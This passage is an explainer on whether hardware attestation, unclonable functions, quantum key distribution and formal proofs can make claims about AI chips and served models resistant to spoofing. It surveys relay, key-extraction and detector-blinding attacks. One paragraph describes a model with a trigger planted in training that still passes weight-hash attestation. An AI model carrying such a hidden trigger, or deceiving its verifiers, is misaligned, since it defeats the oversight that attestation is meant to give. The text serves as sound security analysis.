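# Evaluating claims that hardware or physics can stop AI systems from being spoofed

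## What hardware-based verification claims about an AI system

Hardware-based verification uses a physical property of a computer to check a claim about it remotely, so that the checker need not take the operator's word for it. The property may be a secret key inside a chip, the random flaws in a piece of silicon, the time a signal takes to travel, or a box that shows damage when someone opens it. For AI systems, such claims include "this chip is in Malaysia" and "this server is running the model you paid for". The prover makes the claim and the verifier checks it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow these terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND. To spoof a scheme is to make the verifier accept a false claim.

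Proposals for hardware-based verification often claim that spoofing is impossible or nearly so. Readers can't judge this claim without knowing which of four statements it covers, and people tend to confuse the four.

### Four different statements

The simplest claim is that a device is one particular unit, or at least a genuine product of a particular maker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals for a registry that would give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and track it from the factory to its destruction, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Spoofing identity doesn't require sophisticated methods. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that the group at the server maker Super Micro Computer is accused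 of using fake equipment to fool an American inspector. One broker has since pleaded guilty, while the company's co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Relabelled goods also appear in the records of five prosecutions surveyed in *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026). It would be harder to pass off a dummy as a chip that can answer a fresh challenge with its own key.

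Another kind of claim is that a particular machine has loaded a particular program or AI model. Customers who pay to use a large model over the internet see only the answers, so the company serving it could substitute a cheaper model without telling them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists lying about which model is deployed among the ways a deployer can be the adversary. The paper examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026. Google, Amazon and the chip maker Nvidia offer components that could prove what is running, but none of the four services gave customers such proof for the model's answers.

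Some proposals would also verify a chip's location, because export rules depend less on which chip it is than on which country it is in. The chip would respond to signals from servers at known places. The obvious way to spoof this is a relay attack, in which the operator keeps a machine at the permitted site that passes each challenge to the real chip abroad and returns the chip's answer as its own. Dummy servers can similarly fool a human inspector into recording machines as present when they are somewhere else.

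The last statement is that the readings came from a physical sensor observing the world. Baker and colleagues propose fitting AI data centres with power meters and similar instruments, so that a verifier can compare the computing that took place with what the operator declared. An operator could cheat by resending last month's readings or by clamping the meter around the wrong cable. The second trick is harder to detect, because the meter works correctly and its signature is genuine. A camera that signs its photos can be fooled in the same way, by pointing it at a screen showing an AI-generated picture.

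Evidence for one of these statements is little or no evidence for the others. For example, a signature that only chip 1,041 could have produced doesn't show where the chip is or what it is running.

### One attestation, step by step

Most schemes for proving a device's identity and software rest on attestation, in which the device signs a report about itself. Attestation needs three tools. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed so that finding a different file with the same fingerprint is infeasible. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement by an authority, here the chip's maker, that a particular public key belongs to a genuine device.

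A hospital might want to send patient records to a language model on a rented server, but only if the server runs a particular software package.

1. Before the sale, the chip's maker places a private key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next program, the bootloader, before handing over to it. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system. The chain can go on to the software that serves the model and the file that holds the model's weights. The resulting hash, or set of hashes, is the measurement *m*.
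3. The hospital's verifier picks a fresh random number, the nonce *n*, and sends it to the server.
4. The device signs *n* and *m* together and returns them with the signature and the certificate.
5. The verifier checks that the maker really signed the certificate, that the public key in the certificate fits the signature on *n* and *m*, that *n* is the number it has just sent, and that *m* equals the value it expects for the approved package.
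6. If every check succeeds, the hospital sends the records.

The final step matters because a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody checks them, as the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes specifications for this kind of hardware, points out in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026).

Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could record one good report, change the software and keep replaying the old report. With it, the verifier can be sure that the device signed the report after the nonce went out. However, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of attestation, notes that a device may gather the values long before it signs them, for instance at start-up. A report signed this morning may therefore describe a server as it was when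 it was last switched on three weeks ago, and *m* may contain no trace of an intruder who has altered the running program since then.

The first program in the chain, the read-only code, hashes the bootloader, but nothing hashes the read-only code itself, so the verifier has to assume that it is trustworthy. Engineers call such a component a root of trust, and trust in everything above it depends on that assumption. On Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the root is a set of keys that the company fuses into the silicon during manufacture, together with a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. Anyone who relies on an H100's report therefore relies on Nvidia's design and on how keys are handled in its factories. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the problem is recursive when the maker generates keys outside the chip, because the equipment that protects those keys on their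 way into the chip needs its own keys, which someone must have installed securely beforehand.

The maker's certificate is also limited, because it normally shows only that the device is a genuine product. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to allow only the laptops it owns onto its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. In the hospital's case, a certificate for a genuine chip does not establish that this chip will receive the records. That also requires a link, or binding, between the report and the connection.

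### What a valid report means

A valid attestation report shows only that someone holding a particular key signed a particular hash after the verifier sent its nonce. To conclude that the approved software is running on that machine, the verifier must also assume that only the chip holds the key and that the chip hashed the same software it then ran. The verifier must also know what the hashed file does before concluding anything about an AI system's behaviour.

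Attestation of AI differs most from attestation of ordinary software in its inclusion of the model's weights. A hash of the weights identifies the file exactly, because changing even one bit changes the hash. But the hash carries no information about how the model will answer a question, so a model that deceives its users can still match the expected value. For example, if someone planted a hidden trigger during training and the developer then published the hash of the finished file as the expected value, every server running the corrupted model would pass.

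Trusted Computing Group says of software in general that a hash "only becomes meaningful once tied to something real like an audit". It suggests that suppliers either pay for one thorough audit that all cloud customers can rely on, or publish their programs and enter each release in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter afterwards. The log stops an operator from introducing a malicious version and hiding it later, but it does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the program. Nobody can read a neural network's billions of weights the way an auditor reads source code, so an audit of one consists mostly of behavioural tests.

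Hardware can help with such tests. A chip could attest that test program *T* ran on the weights with hash *m* and produced a certain score, which is much better evidence than a developer's announcement. But the attestation doesn't show that *T* measures the right thing. Baker and colleagues point out that even a verifier who can firmly establish that a model used less than a certain amount of training computation, or scored below a certain level on a test of dangerous abilities, still needs a separate analysis to show that these thresholds address the danger. They also describe existing tests of risk as limited. If there is already a good argument that a model is safe, attestation can help show that the argument applies to a copy running elsewhere, but it can't supply the argument. If a claim of "verifiably safe AI" is backed only by attestation, all that has been verified is which file was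 loaded.

### An alternative to the stored key

Everything above depends on a private key that stays in the chip for years and must never leave it. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is meant to avoid storing a secret. It is a circuit or object whose responses depend on tiny random manufacturing differences, so two copies of the same design behave differently. A strong PUF responds to a very large number of challenges, and the verifier can compare its responses with ones collected earlier. A weak PUF gives only a few responses, from which the chip rebuilds a key whenever it needs one.

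In AI policy, the think tank IFP asks for attestation "from a physically unclonable private key" in an essay on hardware for verifying AI. Ansari mentions PUFs as a possible basis for a chip registry in a hardware taxonomy, but cautions that their security and feasibility need more research. The word "unclonable" can mislead, because it means only that it is difficult to manufacture a second object with the same flaws. An attacker who can predict the PUF's responses, or read out the key that the chip derives from them, doesn't need to manufacture one.

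### Who wants this, and who holds the machine

The most immediate demand for verification comes from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Ansari observes that the rules assume chips can be followed after sale without providing a way to do so. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is meant to provide one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would require exported chips, within a year of enactment, to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". This definition is broad enough to include both signals from the chip and periodic inspections. Rehman criticises inspections because an operator with enough warning can move the evidence before the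 inspectors arrive.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". If Foster's account is right, it is evidence that Nvidia could build the mechanism. It is not evidence that the mechanism would withstand a smuggler trying to defeat it, which is a harder question. In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security under consideration for the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker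 whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill.

Arms control is another motive for verifying AI through hardware. States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot tell whether rivals are doing the same. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. They focus on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. They also want checks that reveal little, since the openness that proves compliance can make a state less secure. Attestation could help show that a declared data centre did what its owner declared, but a hidden data centre sends no reports, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden computing as a separate task.

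IFP's case is more commercial. Outside evaluators today often need the model itself, which is the developer's most valuable property, and may still be unable to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. IFP wants each AI chip to have an auxiliary "guarantee processor" inside an anti-tamper enclosure, which could certify a test result without disclosing anything else. It estimates that three years and about $30 million would develop the idea far enough for industry to take over. IFP compares the device to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had gone, although winding back odometers became a well-known fraud.

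Cloud customers want proof that the operator of a rented machine cannot read their data or swap their software. Confidential computing is meant to provide this through processor features that isolate and encrypt a program's memory against the operator and attest to what is running. Companies that ship a valuable model inside a product also want these features, so that they can release the decryption key only to an untampered device. Birkholz and colleagues describe this use and count the customer who bought the device among the possible attackers.

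That remark points to the hardest condition for any of these schemes, which is that the party being checked usually has the machine, or has it through a contractor. The importer has the exported chip, the state under inspection has the data centre, and the cloud operator controls a building that its customers never enter. Security engineers call this physical custody, and it lets the attacker open, probe or modify the device. When a company uses attestation to check its own laptops, by contrast, the attacker is malicious software or a distant intruder, and the person holding the laptop wants the check to work. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises and refuse to trust the same device in somebody else's hands.

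An attacker with custody of a device has time, privacy, and control over its power supply and clock. Such an attacker might open the chip's package, disturb its power or clock to cause errors, or infer its secrets from the electricity it draws. Birkholz and colleagues list defences against these attacks for highly protected systems. The attacker can also buy spare chips and ruin them for practice. A single success may be enough, because a key extracted from one chip can sign any nonce and any measurement on any computer, and the result will pass every check in the hospital's list. The cost of even an expensive laboratory would be small compared with the $2.5 billion worth of servers at stake in one alleged smuggling operation.

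Ansari's ratings reflect this. The hardware taxonomy finds a substantial though narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies already sell and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access. *Beyond Training*, which covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Ansari recommends settling for tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has broken into it, rather than aiming for hardware that nobody can break into. A verifier who relies on tamper evidence must be able to return to inspect the machine.

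## What counts as evidence that a scheme resists spoofing

Nobody can test the claim that a scheme is "unspoofable". A testable claim describes an attacker and puts a limit on that attacker's success:

> An attacker with access *A*, knowledge *K* and budget *B* makes the verifier accept the false statement *F* with probability at most *ε*, if assumptions *H* hold.

The threat model consists of the attacker's access, knowledge and budget. Access may be limited to the network or extend to the chip itself. Knowledge covers the design, the firmware and any answers the attacker has already recorded. The budget includes money, time and computing power. The probability *ε* (epsilon) applies to a single attempt, so an operator who can retry a thousand times without consequences may succeed with up to a thousand times that probability. *H* lists the argument's unproven assumptions.

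### A slogan rewritten

"Unclonable, therefore unspoofable" is a common style of argument for PUFs. A maker who wanted to turn it into a testable claim might write:

> An attacker had chip 1,041 on a bench for a week, recorded a million of its responses, knows the circuit and can spend $100,000, but no longer has the chip. The probability that this attacker makes the verifier accept "chip 1,041 answered" is at most one in a billion, if nobody can predict new responses from recorded ones and the verifier's list of expected responses stays secret.

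Very little of this follows from the slogan. Unclonability only rules out a manufactured copy, and this attacker had a week alone with the real chip. It also doesn't rule out false statements about a real chip, such as a claim that it is in one country when it is in another.

*ε* depends heavily on the assumption about prediction. PUF responses are noisy, so the verifier has to accept some errors. Suppose it sends 64 challenges with one-bit answers and allows up to six wrong ones. An attacker who guesses at random will pass about once in 220 billion attempts. An attacker who hasn't cloned the PUF but has a formula that predicts each bit correctly 90% of the time will pass on 54% of attempts.

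### The forgery game

Cryptographers have worked out precisely what it means to claim that a digital signature scheme resists spoofing. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest published the standard definition in 1988, as a game between an attacker and a referee.

1. The referee generates a private key and a public key, and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses a message and the referee returns its signature. The attacker may do this *q* times, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
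3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. The attacker wins if the signature passes the public check and the referee never signed that message.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with a stated amount of computing power, after requesting signatures on any messages it chooses, has at most a tiny probability, *ε*ₛ, of producing a valid signature on a new message. Real devices sign only certain kinds of message, but the definition deliberately allows requests for any message so that a scheme that meets it remains unforgeable whichever messages a device signs.

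The attestation protocol from the hospital example can now have a proof. The verifier sends a random nonce *n* that is *k* bits long, and the device returns a signature on *n* together with its measurement *m*. Suppose that an impersonator has collected *q* genuine reports, on nonces of its own choosing, and has then lost contact with the device. The verifier sends a new nonce. The impersonator succeeds with probability at most

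*ε*ₛ + *q*/2ᵏ.

The proof converts any successful impersonator into a forger. The forger plays the game above and runs the impersonator as a subroutine, giving it the referee's public key. Whenever the impersonator requests a report from the device, the forger gets the signature from the referee, so the impersonator sees exactly what a real device would have sent. The forger then acts as the verifier and sends a random nonce *n*. If the impersonator replies with an acceptable report, that report contains a valid signature on *n* and *m*. The referee has never signed this pair unless *n* equals one of the *q* earlier nonces, which has probability at most *q*/2ᵏ. Otherwise the forger has won the forgery game, and the definition bounds the probability of this by *ε*ₛ.

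Cryptographers call such an argument a reduction because it reduces the security of one thing to the security of another. The formula also helps a designer choose a nonce length. With a 128-bit nonce, storing a trillion old reports gives an attacker about three chances in 10²⁷ of replaying one successfully. With a 32-bit nonce, an attacker with only a million stored reports would succeed about once in 4,300 attempts.

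With a small change, the proof also covers lies about software. Suppose the operator keeps the device throughout, but the device signs only the measurement of what it has actually loaded. To pass off an unapproved program, the operator must then forge a signature on *n* and the approved *m*, because the device never produces one. This adds the accuracy of the device's measurement to the list *H*.

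### Where the proof stops

In the security game, the attacker receives only a public key and some signatures. An operator with custody of a real chip may be able to extract the private key from it. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't cover an attacker with that access.

The game also assumes that the device runs the signature algorithm as written. Sony's PlayStation 3 used a sound, standardised algorithm to check that software came from Sony. That algorithm needs a new secret random number for every signature, but Sony had used the same number each time. In 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that anyone with two such signatures could calculate Sony's private key with simple algebra, without solving the hard problem that the algorithm's security depends on.

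The third gap is the assumption that the impersonator loses contact with the device before the new nonce arrives. Nothing enforces this in practice, and a relay attack depends on keeping that contact. The relayed signature is genuine, so a stronger signature scheme would not stop the attack. A verifier who cares where the chip is, or which machine is at the other end of the connection, has a different *F* and needs other evidence for it.

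### How much each kind of evidence can establish

Reductions are one of several kinds of evidence a maker may offer. The table ranks the main kinds, starting with those that rule out the most attackers.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Any successful attack within the model would also solve a problem believed to be hard | Whether the problem is hard, and whether the device fits the model |
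| Symbolic analysis | No sequence of messages defeats the protocol if the cryptography is perfect | Weak cryptography, leaked keys and anything missing from the model |
| Verified code | The program meets its written specification on every input covered | Wrong specifications and misbehaving hardware |
| Independent attack with full design knowledge | Skilled people with known time and tools failed to break the real device | Attackers with more money or a better idea |
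| Years of public scrutiny | Nobody has published a break, despite having reasons to look | Unpublished breaks, and how hard anyone looked |
| The designer's own tests | The scheme works when nobody cheats, and stops the attacks that the designer thought of | Every other attack |
| Analogy | The idea deserves investigation | Whether the likeness holds for an attacker |

This order is rough, because reductions, symbolic analysis and code proofs cover every attacker within a model, while an attack on a real device can show that the model is wrong. Good evidence for a scheme therefore includes both kinds. When an opponent holds the chip, most of the doubt is about the hardware, so a buyer will usually learn more from a laboratory that tries to break the chip than from another proof about the signature.

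The testing laboratory should have the full design. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure when the enemy has everything except the key, and cryptographers still follow this rule. Testers who have to work out the design may use up their budget before they reach the weak point, in which case their failure reflects the missing documentation more than the chip's security. Similarly, the strength of a security certificate as evidence depends mostly on which attacks the certifying laboratory tried.

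Analogy is the weakest kind of evidence, though it is common in writing about AI and hardware. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach, and compares them to a circuit breaker, which trips on current regardless of what the software does and so cannot be "tricked". Software can't override a breaker, but a person with access to the fuse box can run a wire around it. The analogy therefore works for an AI system without physical access but fails for an operator with custody of the hardware, who is the usual opponent in hardware verification.

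### Why failed attacks never prove security

The claim in the template covers every attacker within the budget, so a failed attack shows only that one of them did not succeed. Repetition helps less than it does in ordinary safety testing. A thousand crash tests on randomly chosen cars give an upper bound on how often such cars fail, but a thousand failed attacks don't give a similar bound, because the next attacker is not chosen at random and can read reports of the earlier attempts and try something else.

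A scheme can be flawed even if experts have failed to break it for decades. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company had discovered flaws in cryptographic schemes now in use on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical and as old as the schemes, so earlier experts had either missed them or kept quiet. The companies report no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. Their statement doesn't name the affected schemes, so the owner of a chip that signs attestation reports can't tell from the statement whether the chip uses one of them.

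The same statement nevertheless says that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, similarly bases confidence on the ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, rather than on an absence of attacks. This is compatible with the logical point, because survival is evidence whose weight depends on how hard people tried to break the system. For this reason, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, asks AI companies in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) to publish their failed attempts too, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

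Public scrutiny also exposes bad attacks, so a claimed break should be checked as carefully as a claim that a chip is unbreakable. In 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, the basis of much new cryptography. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) recounts that by 15 August, Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry had proved that the algorithm couldn't solve the problem it was aimed at. Their proof applied to the algorithm itself, so fixing Simon's analysis wouldn't make it work.

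### A reduction moves the doubt to its assumption

A reduction is reassuring only to the extent that the underlying problem is hard. For the problems in practical use, the main evidence of hardness is that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed to find them. A reduction is still useful because it replaces many doubts about a new scheme with a single doubt about an old, well-studied problem. But new discoveries can weaken the evidence that the problem is hard, as the events of November 2026 showed.

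A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In one lattice problem, learning with errors, the solver must find a secret *s* from many equations of the form *b* = *a*·*s* + *e*, where each *e* is a small random error and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. School algebra would recover *s* if there were no errors, but the errors appear to make the problem hard even for quantum computers, which could break most older signature schemes. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore standardised two lattice schemes, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. An attesting chip could sign its reports with ML-DSA.

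Both standards use structured lattices for speed, with equations that come from a few repeating algebraic blocks. Their security therefore also depends on the assumption that the repetition doesn't help an attacker. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted the official security analysis of Kyber, the design behind ML-KEM. According to that analysis, the best known attacks did not use the structure. This was true of the known attacks, but it did not prove that no attack could use the structure.

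On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-found quantum algorithm that does use the structure. For *k* blocks of size *n*, CIRG gives its running time as roughly *n* raised to the power poly(*k*)·log *n*, leaving out less important factors. For fixed *k* this is "quasi-polynomial" growth, which is much slower than the exponential growth that designers want an attacker to face. The simplest such function, *n* to the power log₂ *n*, rises from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹ when *n* doubles from 256 to 512, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

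None of this makes the standards breakable today. The panel calls the amount of computation the attack needs "galactic", because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need much less computation. The speed-up also applies as *n* grows, whereas the standards gain strength by adding blocks while *n* stays at 256. The panel expects the attack to improve, but considers it an open question whether improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. In the template's terms, *ε* hasn't measurably changed for any realistic *B*, but an item in *H* has become weaker.

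NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to move to them faster, and called it "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools improve. These positions are consistent because the systems that the standards replace are easier for a quantum computer to break.

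Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, so the search increased confidence in some assumptions and reduced it in others. Another assumption also weakened, as the panel's notes mention separate attacks on structured lattices using ordinary computers. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles, and give only a slight speed-up.

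The panel recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another, and combining schemes that have different mathematical foundations. This advice is hard to apply to a root of trust. A web server can get a new signature algorithm in an update, but if a chip's read-only start-up code accepts only one algorithm, that algorithm can't be replaced during the chip's life. A maker who promises attestation for a chip's ten-year life is therefore also predicting that nobody will break the mathematics behind its algorithm in that time.

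### Quantum key distribution: a sound proof about the wrong device

Some schemes rely on the laws of physics instead of hardness assumptions. Quantum key distribution, which lets two parties agree on a secret key by exchanging light, is the best test of whether this removes the problem. It has a rigorous proof, commercial products and a long record of attacks. Its users need to verify that nobody else has their key.

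Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard proposed the first protocol in 1984. The sender, Alice, encodes each bit in the polarisation of a single photon, choosing at random between an upright and a diagonal alphabet. The receiver, Bob, measures each photon in a randomly chosen alphabet. They then announce their alphabets publicly and keep only the bits for which their choices matched. Quantum mechanics prevents an eavesdropper, Eve, from copying a photon whose polarisation she doesn't know. If she measures the photon and sends a replacement, she picks the wrong alphabet half the time, and Bob then gets a wrong bit half the time. Eve therefore causes errors in a quarter of the bits that Alice and Bob keep, and they discover these errors by comparing a sample.

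In 2000 Peter Shor and John Preskill proved that the protocol yields a secret key as long as the error rate stays below about 11%, however much computing power Eve has. But Alice and Bob need a way to confirm that their public messages come from each other, usually a short secret shared in advance. Otherwise Eve could impersonate each of them to the other.

The proof describes a receiver that measures single photons. Real receivers of the time used avalanche photodiodes, sensors held at such a high voltage that one photon sets off a pulse of current. Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010) that bright light shone down the fibre lowers this voltage. The detector then can't register single photons and responds only to flashes above a certain brightness. Eve can measure Alice's photons and send Bob flashes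 that register only if he chooses the same alphabet as she did. Bob's record becomes a copy of Eve's, and the error rate doesn't rise.

Lydersen's group demonstrated this control over the detectors of two products, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ's QPN 5505, and designed an eavesdropping device from off-the-shelf parts. In 2011 Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues built a complete eavesdropper and captured the whole key from a research system running over 290 metres of fibre. The attacks exploited a false assumption in *H* about the detector, and did not require copying a photon or finding a mistake in Shor and Preskill's mathematics.

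Researchers at Toshiba argued that correctly operated detectors would resist blinding, and Lydersen's group answered with a method that blinded detectors by heating them. ID Quantique added a countermeasure that randomly varied the detector's sensitivity, so that Eve's control would show up in the statistics. Anqi Huang and colleagues, some of them from ID Quantique, tested it in 2016 and found that it stopped the original attack but not a modified one. A fuller version with a security proof also failed, because the proof relied on a property that the real detectors lacked.

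Others changed the protocol so that its security proof relied on fewer assumptions about the hardware. In measurement-device-independent schemes, which Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed in 2012, Alice and Bob both send light to a station in the middle. Even if Eve runs the station and all its detectors, she doesn't learn the key. Alice and Bob still have to trust their own light sources.

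Device-independent schemes go further and treat the quantum equipment as sealed boxes of unknown make. Over many rounds, Alice and Bob each give their box one of two inputs, then compute a score *S* from how often the outputs agree. *S* can't exceed 2 if the boxes follow instructions prepared in advance, but it can reach 2√2, about 2.83, if they share entangled particles. A score well above 2 guarantees that the outputs are partly unpredictable to Eve. Blinded detectors can't fake the score, provided that Alice and Bob count the rounds in which a box gives no output.

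This condition makes the scheme hard to use, since ordinary optical links lose most of their photons. In 2022 David Nadlinger and colleagues at Oxford ran a complete version with two trapped ions about two metres apart. They used 1.5 million entangled pairs over eight hours to produce a key of 95,628 bits, or roughly three bits a second. Other groups have used longer fibres, at still lower rates. The scheme also still assumes that the rooms leak nothing, that the questions are chosen at random, and that the ordinary computers that process the answers can be trusted. Jonathan Barrett, Roger Colbeck and Adrian Kent pointed out in 2013 that a malicious box could store one day's key and leak it through the public messages of a later session. Device independence makes the list *H* much shorter, but the remaining assumptions are the ones that matter when an attacker has custody of the room.

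### Can proofs cover physical machines?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend mathematical proof from software to hardware. They mainly argue that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They propose "provably compliant hardware", which would refuse to run any program that lacked a machine-checkable proof of good behaviour. They also argue that anything weaker than proof is inadequate. Because a computer has finitely many states, they reason, Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, and a capable enough attacker may find it.

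Gödel's theorem connects truth and proof within a formal theory, but it can't establish that the theory correctly describes a physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro write that guaranteed security needs precise formal models of the hardware, the adversary's abilities and the outcomes to avoid. They recognise that this work is still to be done, and they list tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems. They would like proofs that a device detects "every physically possible attack". A proof about a chip's intended circuit would miss one attack they describe, in which a saboteur adds a hidden capacitor that slowly charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door.

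In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) thinks that modelling is the hard part, and hard enough to defeat the programme for the foreseeable future. For example, engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but the guarantee didn't cover a short circuit or a defective transistor, let alone a successful landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

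Much of Dickson's case concerns threats such as engineered viruses, where a proof of harmlessness might require simulating the human body. A reader commented on the essay that the actual proposals are often narrower, such as AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted area. This is a reasonable defence of hardware verification, since a model of a chip doesn't need to include human biology. But another of Dickson's objections applies fully to chips. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wires and no back door. Dickson expects that guaranteeing this match will need intensive, continuing physical inspection. Customers who use a service over the internet have no straightforward way to match the proof to the machine. Attestation is supposed to solve this problem, but its reports also come from hardware, which has to be verified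 too.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that engineers can design new systems with verification in mind, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. They also don't have to simulate everything, since one can prove that a weight swinging on a spring conserves energy, and so put limits on its motion for all time, without computing its path. He added that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that the models can be based on it. For example, a purely digital model can't represent Rowhammer, an attack in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in the next row, so he would add the physics of the memory cells to the model.

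Critics in the same debate responded that nobody derives the behaviour of real components from fundamental physics. Engineers use approximations that suit one application and adjust them to fit measurements. A gap between two approximations is a natural place for an attack.

The history of quantum key distribution supports parts of both positions. Shor and Preskill's theorem applied to every eavesdropper, as Tegmark and Omohundro would expect, and attackers had to get around it. They succeeded because the designers, though right about quantum mechanics, were wrong about how one electronic component behaves in bright light. A better model would have included the component's voltage, as Omohundro can point out, but the designers learned that the voltage mattered from the people who broke the system. On present evidence, Dickson is right about where proofs of physical security fail, but such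 proofs are still worth having for the attacks they exclude.

### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proofs about software used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that the AI model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the method. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers' system converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. The work also found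 hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

A fuzz test shows only that the attempted attacks failed, while a proof covers every input within its limit. Proofs now take far less work than they did, which changes how these two rows of the table compare. This also partly contradicts Dickson's prediction that AI would bring major help with formal verification only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. Dickson had allowed that AI would get better at proving theorems, but thought models and specifications were the greater difficulty.

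In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, find that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifying what a program should do and choosing the right assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

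For attestation, the natural targets for proof are small programs that everything else depends on, such as the read-only start-up code and the verifier's software for checking reports. Claude's proofs cover compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, and not just their source code. A verifier could therefore take the hash of the exact file that a proof covers and accept only that hash as the measurement *m*. This would partly answer Dickson's question about whether the thing in the proof is the thing in use. But the proof also assumes that the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes, and an operator who disturbs the chip's power supply at the right moment can make that assumption false without changing the file.

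## Arbiter PUFs and the machine-learning attacks on them

The claim about chip 1,041 assumed that nobody can predict a PUF's new responses from recorded ones. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on the arbiter PUF, a circuit that compares the speed of two identically designed paths through a chip. It is a strong PUF that takes up little space and stores no key, which makes it attractive for tags and smartcards too cheap to carry ordinary cryptography. Attackers have learned to predict the responses of most published versions.

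### A race through 64 stages

The circuit sends an electrical signal into an upper and a lower path at the same moment. The paths run through *n* stages, and the challenge has one bit for each stage. If a stage's bit is 0, the two signals stay on their paths. If it is 1, they swap paths. At the end, a component called the arbiter outputs a single bit recording which signal arrived first. The two paths are designed to be identical, but manufacturing makes each transistor slightly faster or slower than intended, so the output for a given challenge varies from chip to chip.

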